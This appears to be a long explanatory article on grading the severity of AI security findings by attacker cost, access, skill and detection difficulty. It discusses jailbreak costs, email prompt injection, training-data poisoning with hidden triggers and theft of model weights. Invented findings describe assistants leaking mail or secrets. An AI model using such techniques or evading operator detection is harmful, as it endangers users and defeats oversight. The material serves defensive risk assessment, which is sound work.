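# Measuring attacker cost and detection difficulty in AI security findings, and adjusting severity for them

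## What a severity grade measures

A severity grade is a label, commonly running from low to critical, that an organisation gives a reported security weakness to show how serious it is. Software companies have used these grades for many years. AI developers now receive similar reports about ways to make a chatbot give out dangerous instructions or make an automated assistant act against its user. The harm an attack could do usually sets the starting grade. The grade can then change depending on the resources an attacker would need and whether the operator, who runs the system and could inspect its records, would notice the attack.

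Nobody has settled how far attacker cost and detection difficulty should change a severity grade. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that no agreed framework exists for describing the severity of a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had earlier drawn the same lesson about the whole industry from the shutdown of its model Claude Fable 5 that June. Part of the problem is that people use "severity" for several different quantities.

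### From a finding to a priority

A finding is a reported and reproducible way to make an AI system cause harm or break its rules. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and proposed a common form, uses "flaw" for any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a system's policy, whether or not anyone intends harm or harm has happened. An "incident" is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers prefer the first term and security professionals the second. A finding is therefore a reported, reproducible flaw. It may not have hurt anyone yet, so its severity grade is partly a forecast.

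Findings about AI systems come from quite different kinds of attack:

- **Jailbreak.** The attacker gives a model an input that makes it produce what its safeguards exist to block. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking.
- **Prompt injection.** The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them against its user's interest. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that an injection causes to look up and return another customer's order.
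- **Poisoning of training data.** The attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The misbehaviour may stay dormant until a particular word or situation, the trigger, appears.
- **Theft of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines, outside the developer's view and without the filters the developer placed around it.

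Impact is the harm a successful attack does, regardless of how hard the attack is to carry out or detect. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that an assessment has to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society, and a single label can easily blur the two.

Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) combines the chance that someone starts the attack with the chance that the attack, once started, does damage. For a deliberate attacker, the first estimate depends on intent, capability and choice of target. It also needs a time period, such as the next six months, because almost any attack becomes likely given enough time.

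Risk puts likelihood and impact together as expected harm in a given setting. For a repeatable attack one can write it as

risk = N × p × H

where N is the number of attempts in the period, p the share that succeed, and H the harm each success does. Attacker cost works mainly through N, because fewer people will try something expensive. What counts as expensive depends on the alternatives, though. NIST describes attackers who respond to a safeguard by picking another target, changing method or adding resources, with the more sophisticated ones tending towards the path of least resistance. Detection works in two places. An operator who notices an attack can close the account or repair the weakness, which cuts N, and can sometimes step in before the damage is complete, which cuts H.

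Writers disagree about which of these "severity" refers to, often without saying so. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual scale for ordinary software weaknesses, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that its base score measures severity, not risk. NIST defines a vulnerability's severity as the relative importance of fixing it, which depends on context and can be judged from the potential harm. Anthropic treats the real-world risk that a jailbreak creates as a major consideration in grading it. So two organisations can agree on every fact about a finding and still grade it differently, because one is grading harm and the other something close to expected harm. Severity is best understood as the grade a finding receives, reported together with what the grading scheme takes into account.

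Barlow, who writes for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, argues that a severity grade should not reflect the attacker's ingenuity at all. She says a blunt jailbreak that crosses a line the customer cares about can matter more than an elegant one that doesn't. Intigriti has a commercial interest in this view because it sells severity tables built around customers' worst cases, but she is right about ingenuity. Cleverness does not make a technique more harmful, and if the technique took great effort to find, that is a reason to expect fewer attacks. Her argument does not address the use of effort as evidence of how likely an attack is. She already looks beyond impact herself, since she wants the reward to reflect how repeatable the harmful outcome is.

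Priority is the order in which an operator deals with its findings. It depends on risk, how much work a repair takes, and whether a repair exists at all. An operator may sensibly fix a moderate problem in an afternoon before starting on a severe one that will take three months, provided it does something to contain the severe one in the meantime.

### Equal harm, different responses

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, however, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that it went from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

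If a researcher reports one such jailbreak on each model, and the help each model then gives is equally dangerous, a grade based only on impact would be the same for both reports. (This assumes the later model isn't more capable, which would raise its impact.) But the operator should respond to them differently. People who are merely curious and fairly skilled could find the ten-minute jailbreak, so the operator should assume that others already have, and should restrict the model on that subject at once, before working out a proper repair. A jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work deters casual users and may also give the operator a long run of odd requests to notice. In that case, the operator could defensibly keep the service open while engineers repair the safeguard, and search past records for anyone trying the same approach.

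An operator could not defensibly ignore the seven-hour finding, because a group that seriously wanted biological help would hardly give up over one working day. The UK government presented the rise as a roughly 40-fold improvement, which fairly describes the safeguards, but Davies notes that every system still broke. For a harm this large, both reports probably belong in the top band, and the difference in attacker effort should affect how fast the operator responds and what it does first.

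Gaps of this size have persisted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000.

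### Work factor and compromise recording

Both adjustments are older than the AI industry. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure computers. They added two more from physical security, but warned that these apply "only imperfectly to computer systems".

"Work factor" is the amount of resources needed to get around a protection, and the principle is to compare it with the resources of a likely attacker. For example, a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, so the password may be adequate against that person. A computer making a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. The password's strength therefore depends on the attacker as well as the password itself.

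The calculation works because the attacker has a fixed list of possibilities to try. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that many computer protections offer no such list. Defeating them by systematic trial may be logically impossible, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for an implementation error. They thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that would take.

"Compromise recording" means keeping a reliable record of breaches as a partial substitute for preventing them. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its plan can draw up another. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by breaking the cabinet, so the next person to open it will know. This approach is less reliable on computers because a break-in usually causes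 no physical damage. A clever intruder can also undo the logical damage, including the stored records of the tampering, so nobody can guarantee that the owner will find out.

Smith wrote in *Security Design Principles* in 2012 that most analysts and developers had come to embrace both ideas, through calculations about passwords and encryption keys and through event logs and audits. He also noted that neither idea appears among the principles in the textbook Saltzer co-wrote in 2009, and suspected that work factor involves too many subtle trade-offs to make a simple rule.

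The 1975 doubts apply unevenly to AI. Looking for a jailbreak is a search for a mistake, with no list to exhaust, so nobody can calculate the effort required as they can for guessing a password. AISI instead has experts carry out the search and times them. This gives a measured time, but it depends on who searched and on their luck, and a different team might have needed two hours or twenty. The doubt about records has weakened in one respect, because someone who only sends prompts to a model on a company's servers ordinarily cannot alter the company's logs. However, nobody may read those logs in time, and they contain no record of what a thief does with stolen weights at home.

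### Finding the flaw and noticing the attack

Graders often confuse discoverability with detection difficulty. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain a technique, while detection difficulty is how unlikely the operator is to notice an attack in time to limit the harm. A technique can rate high on one and low on the other. For example, a jailbreak posted on a public forum is highly discoverable, but it may be easy to detect because the operator can read the post and search its logs for the same wording.

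Discovery cost is the one-time cost of finding a technique that works, and per-use cost is the cost of each further successful attack. Anthropic draws a similar line in its draft framework, where it scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from the effort of turning it into a working attack. If D is the discovery cost, c the cost of one attempt and p the share of attempts that succeed, then the average cost of each success, after n of them, is

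D/n + c/p

The first term shrinks with each use, while the second stays constant. The AISI and FAR.AI figures above concern D. They are a good guide to how soon a new attacker will get in without help, but a poor one after someone publishes the method, because D then falls almost to zero for everyone else.

### Three invented findings

The findings in this table are invented, and so are all their figures.

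| Invented finding | What happens | What the attacker needs | How often it works | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prompt injection | Hidden instructions in an email make an office assistant send out its user's mail | One email | One time in four | An ordinary log line |
| B: universal jailbreak | A model helps with cyber attacks | 40 expert hours and $2,000 to find the technique | 80% of the time, once found | 300 flagged queries during the search |
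| C: poisoned training data | An agent leaks secrets when a trigger appears | Write access to the training data, and 250 planted documents | Not specified | None after training |

The attack in Finding A takes little effort to repeat. An attacker needs four emails on average for each success, and one email to each of 100 employees would open about 25 mailboxes, if the attempts are independent. The attack leaves a record, but the record looks like any other line in the log, so it does little to make detection likely.

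With B, attackers spend nearly all the money and time at the start. An attacker who uses the technique once has spent $2,000 and 40 hours on that use. Spread over 1,000 successes, that is $2 and 2.4 minutes each, plus the money and time needed for an average of 1.25 attempts. The 300 flagged queries are also sent during the search for the jailbreak. They give the operator a chance to catch the person developing it, but anyone who later buys or copies it doesn't need to send them.

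Money is a poor measure of how difficult C is to carry out. Writing 250 documents costs very little, but most people can't carry out the attack because they cannot write to the training data. A contributor who already has that access has almost nothing else to overcome, whereas an outsider would first have to get it, perhaps by stealing an account or getting hired. Any single figure for attacker cost therefore assumes a particular attacker. To catch C, an operator has to examine the data before training ends.

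## Measuring an attacker's effort in hours, queries and money

Testers usually measure an attacker's effort in hours of expert work, queries sent to the model, or dollars. Converting between these units requires assumptions, which can change the result by more than the difference between two competing models.

### What each unit leaves out

Expert hours measure how long a skilled person works before an attack succeeds. They suit jailbreaks because finding one depends largely on having ideas, which takes time. But they leave out the work done by the expert's computer. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes AISI staff using a program that sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it answered a question about a biological weapon. An afternoon spent running that program and an afternoon spent typing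 prompts by hand both count as a few expert hours, but the program leaves thousands of entries in the operator's log, compared with perhaps fifty for the manual session.

A query count captures that difference, and an operator can use it to estimate how far a limit on queries would slow an attacker down. But some queries take far more work to prepare than others, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks by the total computation they need. By that measure, larger model size gave strong protection against one computation-heavy family of attacks, which compute a working prompt from a model's internals, but little protection against ready-made templates, which need little computation. An attacker can also run the computation-heavy search on a substitute model and use the result against a larger target, whose operator may then see only a handful of queries. Within a single model, the computation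 needed varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm.

A tester can add up labour, computing and purchases by converting them all to dollars. Finding B, the invented universal jailbreak from the previous section, took 40 expert hours and $2,000 to find. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the total is $6,000, two-thirds of it labour that wouldn't appear on the model provider's bill. A hobbyist might value the same 40 hours at nothing. Dollar figures also go out of date quickly, now that an AI model can break into AISI's hardest simulated company network for a median of $168 a run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

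### The chance of success over several tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt does not affect the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Finding A, the invented prompt injection that arrives by email, has a 25% chance of working with a single email. The attacker's chance of at least one success rises to 68% with four emails, 90% with eight and 96% with eleven. All of these figures are accurate, so an attack success rate is ambiguous unless it is reported with the number of attempts.

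The formula can also convert a success rate over several attempts into a rate per attempt. The security company Gray Swan, for example, reports how often prompt injections succeed within 15 attempts. The system in Finding A would score almost 99% on such a test. A system that scored 20% would have a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt. The two systems' rates differ about fivefold over 15 attempts but about seventeenfold per attempt. The 15-attempt gap is smaller because allowing many attempts pushes every weak system's score towards 100%.

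The previous section put the average cost of the attempts behind each success at c/p, where c is the cost of one attempt. To see why, let E be the average amount an attacker spends before succeeding. The attacker always pays for a first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start, facing the same expected cost again. So

E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p

If each email in Finding A costs five cents to write and send, a success costs 20 cents on average. The cost to an individual attacker varies a good deal with luck. More than half of attackers succeed by the third email, while one in ten still has not succeeded after eight.

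### When the tries are not independent

Both formulas can be badly wrong if attempts share a common cause of success or failure. For example, Finding A might work one time in four because a quarter of office assistants run a vulnerable configuration and always obey the hidden instructions, while the rest never do. An attacker who emails 100 employees, each with a separately configured assistant, still opens about 25 mailboxes. But an attacker who wants one particular person's mail has a 25% chance of getting it however many emails they send, whereas four independent attempts would give a 68% chance.

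Readers can rarely tell from a published average whether retrying a refused request would help an attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets past refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each try were independent, the expected number of tries needed to get past refusal would have risen nearly fivefold, but ten tries would still get past Astra's refusal at least once 59% of the time. If the same 8.5% of requests always get through and the others never do, retrying makes no difference. In either case, a request that the model does not refuse may still meet other safeguards. A tester can distinguish the two cases by repeating the same attack on the same request, and an attack success rate is much more useful when the tester has done so.

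An expert may also learn something from each refusal about where the boundary lies, so p rises as the search goes on and the formula overstates the cost. But operators raise the cost when they block accounts or repair weaknesses, and an attacker who has to replace a banned account pays more than c for the next attempt.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

The most detailed dollar figures come from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. The testers ran 1,000 random combinations against each model, plus 500 that one experienced tester had put together by hand.

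The testers aimed each attack at requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The testers ran attacks that passed both stages on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. Testing in stages saved the expense of running every attack on all 72 requests.

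| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The c/p formula applies here too, with a whole candidate attack in place of a single query. Testing a candidate cost about $3.65 on Grok, where 6.3% of candidates worked, and about $5.00 on Gemini, where 1.8% worked. The gap between the two models therefore comes mostly from how often attacks succeed, and less from the cost of running them.

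An average of this kind treats 63 variations on one idea as 63 discoveries. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would spend to find just one reliable jailbreak in a given domain. Their formula is roughly

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried per success × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Each remaining candidate gets a fuller test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish with reasonable confidence between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75%. The last factor raises the cost when the successful attacks share most of their ingredients, since the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

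For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, this method gives $206. An attacker who skipped the quick screen and tested every candidate in full would pay $954. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's public announcement, gives $24 for the same model and domain. So the cost of jailbreaking the same model in one domain with the same attacks can vary fortyfold depending on the accounting. But the ranking of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their formula. A grader can reasonably use these results to say that Grok 4.5 was easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but shouldn't treat $58 as close to a market price.

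The announcement also overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that worked in every domain tested, but the technical report counts any attack that is universal in at least one domain. Neither random nor expert-guided search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

Some costs are missing from all of these figures. The price per query covers only the provider's charges, not the wages of the people who built the toolkit or the value of the toolkit itself. FAR.AI acknowledges that an attacker without its tools would face a different absolute price. The testers also checked only that the dangerous answers were specific, relevant and usable in form, not that they were accurate. An attacker who needs correct answers might have to spend more to identify them.

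Grading errors probably made the models look harder to jailbreak than they were. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the automated graders counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes. In biology they missed a third. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect biological jailbreak would have scored about 67% and failed the 75% test. They can't have been spread quite evenly, because the expert-guided attacks registered ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. But finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed 11% of successes.

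### What a search that finds nothing can establish

Zero successes do not mean that p is zero. Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and all of them fail. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run of failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 20 failed emails, a tester could say only that an injection works less than about 15% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the bound drops to 0.3%.

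FAR.AI ran 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, so probably fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn that way are universal. But an attacker needs only one, and the pool contains 100 million combinations. If the sample was representative, up to about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues calculate the $14,200 figure by putting the rule of three's largest plausible success rate into their cost formula. They state with 95% confidence that an attacker will have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation only bounds the average cost. If 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would need to try about 333 on average, but one attacker in twenty would succeed within about 17. The report also gives the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as for every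 domain on the two stronger models. The figure is best read as the limit of what the test could detect, and a grader can't use it to determine which of these models is hardest to break.

The bound also doesn't cover other kinds of attack. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. This matters for GPT-5.6 because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. At the assumed $100 an hour, $14,200 buys 142 hours of expert work, so AISI's route may have been much cheaper than the supposed minimum.

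The results do not strictly conflict. AISI's testers could see the reasoning of the system that monitors the model, the exact wording of the policy, and whether each attempt had triggered an alarm, none of which real attackers can see. By launch, OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI's testers reported, and FAR.AI tested the model the following week. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A grader who saw only the leaderboard would conclude that most attackers could not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that would be true only of attackers who stick to fixed combinations of known techniques.

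Even a very large automated search can miss what people find, so hours of computing can't be converted into hours of expert time at a fixed rate. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which comes to more than $700,000 at an assumed dollar per chip-hour. The best attack it found completed 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when OpenAI first tried it against the full safeguards, and none after OpenAI made further repairs.

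### AISI's expert hours

The 40-fold rise described in the previous section, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, compares two different activities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the tester who took 10 minutes found and applied a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour test required a new universal jailbreak. The shorter time therefore leaves out most of the work of discovery, which somebody else had already done, while the longer time includes it. The figure still fairly describes what an expert faced on each occasion, but it doesn't show how long it would have taken to break the earlier model if nobody had published an attack on it.

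The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends almost as much on the topic of the request as on the choice of model. Davies, who leads UK AISI's testing team, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Comparable attacks on different companies' latest models took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. UK AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests within a protected category without any jailbreak, so an attacker needed only a single query for those. A finding therefore needs an effort figure for the particular harm it enables, because a model's general reputation for being hard to break is a poor guide to that effort.

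Smarter models are not automatically harder to attack, either. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

In more recent results, expert effort is still measured in hours. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that AISI had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's test set. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and when OpenAI published it, nobody outside the company had confirmed whether the changes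 worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the time only as "within hours". OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a higher refusal rate does not show how many hours a jailbreak would take.

### How the tester affects the result

Davies himself calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and the tester's share in the result can be large.

The leaderboard isolates the effect of skill unusually well, because the random and expert-guided attacks drew on the same techniques. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Knowing which techniques to combine therefore raised the success rate 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. These results come from one expert, and another might have done better or worse. UK AISI expects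 that a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop an attack like the 7-hour one, but it does not estimate how much longer.

The hours an attack takes also depend on how well the attackers know the target. OpenAI notes that its regular outside testers do not start from scratch with each model and that many build up knowledge and techniques over time. If such a team takes six hours on one model and six on its successor, the safeguards may have improved as fast as the team did, and a newcomer would then find the second model much harder. Davies expects attacks to grow more complex wherever determined attackers keep working, so the hours could stay flat for years while the knowledge required increased.

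Special access reduces the measured effort further. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its defences, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the option to switch off individual protections during tests. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, but the resulting hours underestimate what the same experts would have needed from outside, by an amount that nobody has published.

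Stopping the clock at the first success also makes each time a single observation that depends heavily on luck. If an expert were equally likely to find a jailbreak in every hour of searching, one observed time of 7 hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. The 95% interval for the ratio between AISI's two models would run from barely above 1 to more than 1,600. The assumption is crude, especially for the 10-minute test, where the tester used a known attack. But the calculation suggests that the later model really was harder to jailbreak and that the ratio of 40 deserves little weight. Having several testers work separately on each model would narrow the range considerably.

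If a team gives up after 20 hours without finding an attack, the correct record is "more than 20 hours". Leaving that search out and averaging only the successful ones makes a model look easier to break than it is. Testing dozens of models or topics and publishing only the strongest resistance has the opposite effect.

Most of these biases make attacks appear to take less effort than an ordinary outsider would need. But a grader shouldn't simply scale up the figure, because outsiders have advantages of their own. If fifty people searched independently, each needing 7 hours on average, and luck worked as described above, the first success would come after about eight minutes on average. The total effort would still be 7 person-hours, but the operator would have only those eight minutes before the first success. If the successful searcher then posted the technique, the other 49 could stop looking.

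### Counting documents

The natural measure of effort for poisoning is the number of documents the attacker has to plant. Hours, queries and money fit poorly, since the attacker plants the documents before the model exists and sends no queries until training is over. In 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that contained planted documents. At every size, about 250 were enough to instil a deliberately mild behaviour, which was producing gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

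The attacker has to write roughly the same number of documents whatever the model's size, at least over the range tested. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the training data, as one might have expected, the largest model would have required more than 20 times as many planted documents as the smallest, because it learned from more than 20 times as much text. The experiment did not show that 250 documents would produce something as specific as the leak of secrets in the invented Finding C, or that the number would hold for the much larger models that companies now sell.

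Writing 250 documents by hand would take about 21 hours, assuming five minutes each, and a language model could draft them for very little money. As with Finding C, most attackers would find it harder to get the documents into the training data than to write them.

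## Grading access, skill and prior knowledge

Measures in hours and dollars tend to leave out obstacles such as the write access that Finding C requires, so a grader also needs to record the access, skill and prior knowledge an attack requires.

### What each level of access permits

AI 100-2, NIST's classification of attacks on AI (2025), lists four capabilities that an attacker of a generative model might have. Query access lets the attacker send prompts. Resource control lets them change documents or web pages that the system reads while it works. Training data control lets them alter what the model learns from, and model control lets them alter the model's parameters.

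These categories sort attacks by type, but they are too broad for grading difficulty. Model control, for instance, covers both a customer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on their own examples) through the provider's service and a person who holds a copy of the weights. The provider can monitor the customer and close their account, but it can't monitor or cut off the person with the weights. The ladder below separates such cases, running roughly from the most common access to the rarest.

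| Access | What it permits | NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Content the system will read | Putting instructions in an email, web page or shared file | Resource control |
| Public account | Sending prompts through the ordinary app, with all its safeguards in place | Query access |
| API key (a credential for programs) | Sending prompts automatically and in bulk, often with control over settings such as randomness | Query access |
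| Fine-tuning | Training the provider's model on chosen examples, which can weaken its refusals | Model control |
| Vetted access | Using a less restricted model after the developer has checked who is asking | Query access |
| Write access to training data | Adding to or changing what a future model learns from | Training data control |
| Staff access | Reading or changing internal code, records and safeguards, depending on the job | Potentially all four |
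| Possession of the weights | Running and altering the model anywhere, without the operator's filters or logs | Model control |

The order doesn't hold for every system. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, so an attacker can get the access in the last row of the table with almost no effort. The difficulty of getting write access to training data varies just as much. NIST notes that developers gather much of their text from the public web, and that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, whose contents change if somebody else buys the domain. Getting a document into a small, curated dataset used late in training might instead require a job at the company.

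Even the first row has conditions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using instructions hidden in emails, calendar invitations and shared files. Some calendar settings admit invitations only from known senders, so a colleague or spouse may have access that a stranger lacks. A grader should record how rare the required access is for the particular system, because its position on a general ladder is only a rough guide.

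### What the attacker has to know

Knowledge should be graded separately from access because people can have either one without the other. A contractor may be able to add training documents without knowing how the developer filters them. Someone who reads a leaked description of the filter learns how it works but still cannot add documents.

NIST distinguishes black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything, including the weights. It calls everything in between gray-box. For grading, that middle category needs dividing, which gives four levels:

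1. The attacker knows nothing beyond what any user can see.
2. The attacker knows the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company deploying a model places ahead of each conversation.
3. The attacker knows the design of the safeguards, such as which filters run, what the written policy forbids and what sets off an alarm.
4. The attacker knows the weights, and can use them to calculate which inputs will work.

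The second level is often only slightly harder to reach than the first, because an attacker with ordinary query access can try to make the model reveal its system prompt. The third is much harder for outsiders to reach. AISI's testers had a good deal of this third-level knowledge when they broke GPT-5.6's safeguards.

Researchers sometimes use more knowledge than their attack needs. NIST points out that some attack prompts computed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. Finding such a prompt requires full knowledge of a model that anyone can download, but no secret knowledge of the target. The grade should reflect what an attacker must know about the target, even if the report describes a white-box method.

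### Two kinds of skill

Attacks can require skill in manipulating models (getting them to do what their developers tried to prevent) or skill in the harmful domain, such as virology or breaking into computer networks. There is no reason to expect the two to be correlated, and a finding can require a lot of one and hardly any of the other.

Developing Finding B, the hypothetical universal jailbreak for cyber attacks, takes 40 hours of work by an expert in manipulating models. The developer may know little about hacking, as long as they can tell a real answer from an evasive one. Someone who buys the finished jailbreak can paste it in without understanding it, but may need considerable hacking skill to turn the model's answers into a break-in. The buyer needs much less skill if the model is an agent that can carry out the break-in itself than if it is a chatbot that only explains how.

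Finding A, the prompt injection by email, requires little of either. Nassi and colleagues assumed their attacker was an ordinary person with no expertise in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool models. They wanted to disprove the common industry belief that such attacks need specialists, expensive hardware and inside access.

Recording jailbreaking skill and domain skill separately, instead of as a single grade of "expert", helps a grader predict how the number of capable attackers will change when one skill is no longer needed. Suppose that among people who want to cause a certain harm, one in 1,000 can develop a jailbreak and one in 100 has the domain skill to use it. If the skills are unrelated, only one in 100,000 has both. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, attackers need only the domain skill, and their number grows a thousandfold. If a more capable model supplies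 the domain skill instead, their number grows a hundredfold.

### The Common Criteria points table

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard under which laboratories test security products such as smartcards, combines access, skill, knowledge and time in a single number. Its evaluation manual defines "attack potential" as the effort needed to create and carry out an attack. An evaluator describes one way of attacking the product, grades it on five factors and adds up the points.

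| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from spotting the weakness to completing the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, not exploitable |
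| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The knowledge levels depend on how tightly the developer holds the information. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive information stays within particular teams, and only a few named individuals have critical information. Window of opportunity is the access the attacker needs, measured by how long it lasts or how many copies of the product the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, while "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred copies.

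The total falls into one of five bands, named after the kind of attacker who could manage the attack:

- 0 to 9: Basic
- 10 to 13: Enhanced-Basic
- 14 to 19: Moderate
- 20 to 24: High
- 25 or more: Beyond High

A higher band is better for the defender. The evaluator compares the band with the level of resistance the developer claimed. A product claimed to resist attackers with High potential fails if a 21-point attack succeeds against it.

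The entry "none" works as a gate, meaning that it ends the scoring whatever the other factors are. In the manual's example, an attack on a key takes two weeks, but the owner changes the key every week. Window of opportunity also partly measures detection difficulty, because an attack qualifies for "unlimited" only if the attacker runs no risk of discovery during access. A grader who uses this table and then adjusts for detection would count part of that difficulty twice.

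### Working the sum for Finding C

A grader scoring Finding C, with its 250 poisoned documents, first has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. The table below compares a contributor who already has write access, an outsider who steals a contributor's account, and an outsider who gets hired. The times in the table are assumptions, like the rest of the finding.

| Factor | Existing contributor | Stolen account | New hire |
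|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 (two weeks) | 4 (one month) | 15 (five months) |
| Expertise: proficient | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge: restricted, such as how the developer filters data | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window: less than a day of write access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment: an ordinary computer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Band | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | High |

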